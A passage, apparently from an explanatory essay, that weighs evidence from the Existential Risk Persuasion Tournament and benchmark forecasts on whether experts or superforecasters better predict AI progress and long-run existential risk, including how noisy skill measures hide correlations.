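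Organisers could instead correct the whole panel's forecasts by assuming faster progress than the panel expects. That would have improved the XPT's AI forecasts but worsened the predictions for the laboratory trial, SWE-bench Verified and the 2016 milestones. A correction is useful only if organisers know in advance which questions it applies to, and the evidence so far shows little more than that it usually helps on benchmarks.

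### From benchmarks to 2100

The four AI results in the XPT seem to favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters', but how strongly depends on whether the results are independent. If they were, the probability of all four would be the product of their separate probabilities, which is about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. That would favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

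But the same general improvement in language models led to all four results. At the other extreme, if AI always reached the other three results whenever it reached the hardest one, the probability of all four would equal the smallest individual probability, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The ratio would then drop to less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between the two extremes, probably nearer the lower figure. Adding more mathematics and language benchmarks wouldn't change this much.

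Even strong evidence that AI is progressing quickly would not settle when AGI will arrive, because people disagree about what benchmarks measure. Epoch cites Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose AGI dates differ widely mainly because Erdil considers benchmarks a poorer guide to real ability than Lifland does. Both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about AGI. RE-Bench tasks, for instance, give quick, clear feedback, which researchers working on millions of lines of code rarely get. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were about as accurate.

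In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both sides thought that AI would probably outperform people in almost all mental work by 2100, yet their estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of about 170. Evidence that AI is arriving sooner bears mainly on AI's capabilities, about which the two sides largely agreed, rather than on the risk of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether accurate forecasters in the XPT held particular views about long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This result doesn't support trusting the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their track record, or the experts' 3% because they did better on AI.

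A real link could still exist, because a noisy measure of skill hides correlations. If $R$ is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill, the correlation to expect is

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R}.$$

With $R$ at 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which is easy to miss in a group this size. Most of the 38 questions were unrelated to AI. In the laboratory study, the 15 most accurate forecasters put the chance of a large outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, but Parry and colleagues regard such differences as small. Ten of the 15 were also superforecasters, so the group's estimate may have been lower for that reason rather than because its members had been more accurate.

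Sarma and colleagues say that applying short-range track records to long-range questions is an open problem. They propose regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months ahead, along with research into which early results predict later abilities. The research is more important, because tournaments alone would show who is good at predicting benchmarks but not whether that skill is useful for anything else.

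The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91), because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.
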